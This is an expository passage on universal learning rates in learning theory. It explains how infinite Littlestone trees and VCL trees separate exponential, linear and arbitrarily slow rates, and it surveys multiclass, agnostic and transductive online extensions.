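A class of infinite VC dimension can be learned at an exponential rate. Let the domain consist of disjoint blocks, with k points in the k-th block, and let C contain every set that lies within one block. C shatters each block, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. Suppose the learner labels a point 1 only if that point appeared in the examples with label 1. If the target is a set of ten points with probability 5% each, the expected error after n examples is 0.5 × 0.95^n, or 0.3% for n = 100. If the target has 1,000 points with probability 0.05% each, the expected error is still 48% after 100 examples but falls to 0.3% after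 10,000. Both errors fall exponentially in n, with different constants.

Some classes with an exponential rate are not even nonuniformly learnable. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, each object is a finite set of real numbers, and for each real y there is a concept that labels a set 1 if it contains y. Every infinite part of this class has infinite VC dimension. For any k, take 2^k of the numbers y in that part, give each a different string of k bits, and let the i-th object be the set of those whose i-th bit is 1. The concepts for these numbers shatter the k objects. Since there are uncountably many reals, if the class is divided into countably many parts, at least one part is infinite and therefore has infinite VC dimension. But a single positive example narrows the target to finitely many concepts.

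### The trees that separate the rates

The exponential rate is possible exactly when C has no infinite *Littlestone tree*. This is the binary tree behind the Littlestone dimension, continued for ever, where each finite path from the top fits some concept in C. Infinite Littlestone dimension is a weaker property, because it only requires trees of every finite depth. For example, thresholds with whole-number cut-offs on the positive integers have infinite Littlestone dimension but no infinite tree, because once a point x has the label 0, the cut-off is at most x and only finitely many concepts remain. Similarly, the block class has no infinite tree, because the first label 1 leaves only the subsets of one block. Thresholds on the real line do have an infinite tree, because the range of possible cut-offs can be halved for ever.

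If there is no infinite tree, the learner can use a game in which one player names points and the other labels them. The labelling player wins once no concept in C fits the labels, and a theorem on infinite games gives this player a winning strategy. The learner predicts the opposite of the strategy's label and advances the game only when its prediction is wrong. Each mistake is then a round of the game, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that fits C.

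On random data, the number of examples until the last mistake is random and can be large. The learner therefore runs the procedure on many separate batches and takes a majority vote of the results. If each batch is long enough that most runs succeed, the probability that the vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of batches.

An infinite Littlestone tree rules out any rate faster than 1/n. Suppose we choose a path down the tree by tossing a fair coin at each point, and give the successive points on the path probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with the labels that the path assigns. With n = 2^k examples, the points from the (k + 1)-th onwards have total probability 1/n, so the sample misses all of them with probability about 1/e. The learner can then only guess the label of the (k + 1)-th point, which adds about 1/(11n) to its expected error. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning*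 (2023) extends this argument to show that for each learner there is a single distribution under which the expected error is at least 1/(33n) for infinitely many n.

The boundary between linear and arbitrarily slow rates depends on whether C has an infinite *VC–Littlestone (VCL) tree*. Each node on level k of this tree holds k points, with the top node on level 1, and has one branch for each labelling of its points. Again, for each finite path, some concept in C must fit the labels along it. C therefore shatters larger and larger sets along any path. If C has such a tree, it requires arbitrarily slow rates.

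If C has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the optimal rate is linear. In the corresponding game, the learner makes only finitely many mistakes before finding a number k and a rule that gives an impossible labelling for any k points. From then on C behaves like a class of VC dimension below k, and the one-inclusion graph predictor achieves the rate 1/n. Combining the thresholds on the real line with the block class gives a class of infinite VC dimension with this rate.

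Convex polygons and finite unions of intervals have infinite VCL trees, although both classes are nonuniformly learnable. The two results are compatible because Bousquet and colleagues allow any labels that concepts in C can approximate to every accuracy, even if no single concept fits them exactly. For example, finite unions of intervals can approximate a union of infinitely many intervals in this way, but structural risk minimisation then has no fixed s to use.

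Empirical risk minimisation can learn much more slowly than the best learner in this setting. Divide the domain into blocks, the i-th with 2^i points, and let C contain every subset of a single block that has at least half of the block's points. This class can be learned at an exponential rate. But when all labels are 0, a consistent learner may output a set of unseen points that makes up half of some block, and Bousquet and colleagues construct distributions under which the error of such a learner falls arbitrarily slowly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) analyses consistent learners with sequences instead of trees. In an *eluder sequence* of labelled points, for each point, some concept in the class agrees with all the earlier labels but gets that point wrong.

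### Extensions up to 2026

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) found the same three rates for any fixed finite number of labels. For yes/no labels without the assumption that concepts in C fit them, Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, completed the theory in January 2026. The rates now describe how fast the learner's error approaches that of the best concept in C, and there are four:

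| Class | Optimal rate when C fits the labels | Optimal rate for arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | just short of e^(−n) |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | just faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

"Just short of e^(−n)" means that a learner can achieve e^(−ψ(n)) for any function ψ that grows more slowly than n, but not e^(−n) itself. "Just faster than 1/√n" means that under each distribution the excess error becomes negligible compared with 1/√n, but no faster rate holds for all distributions. Whether a class is finite affects the rate only when the labels are arbitrary, not when the class's concepts fit them. With arbitrary labels, for example, thresholds with whole-number cut-offs are learned slightly more slowly than any finite class.

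The VCL tree also appears in *transductive online learning*, where the examples are not random. An opponent shows the learner all the points in advance, then reveals each label after the learner predicts it. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026) reports that Hanneke, Moran and Shafer proved in 2023 that the best possible number of mistakes on T points is constant if the Littlestone dimension is finite, grows like log T if only the VC dimension is finite, and equals T if the VC dimension is infinite. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) reports that if the bound may depend on the sequence of points, an infinite VCL tree takes the place of infinite VC dimension. It also shows that, with more than two labels, the ordinary trees no longer give the exact condition.
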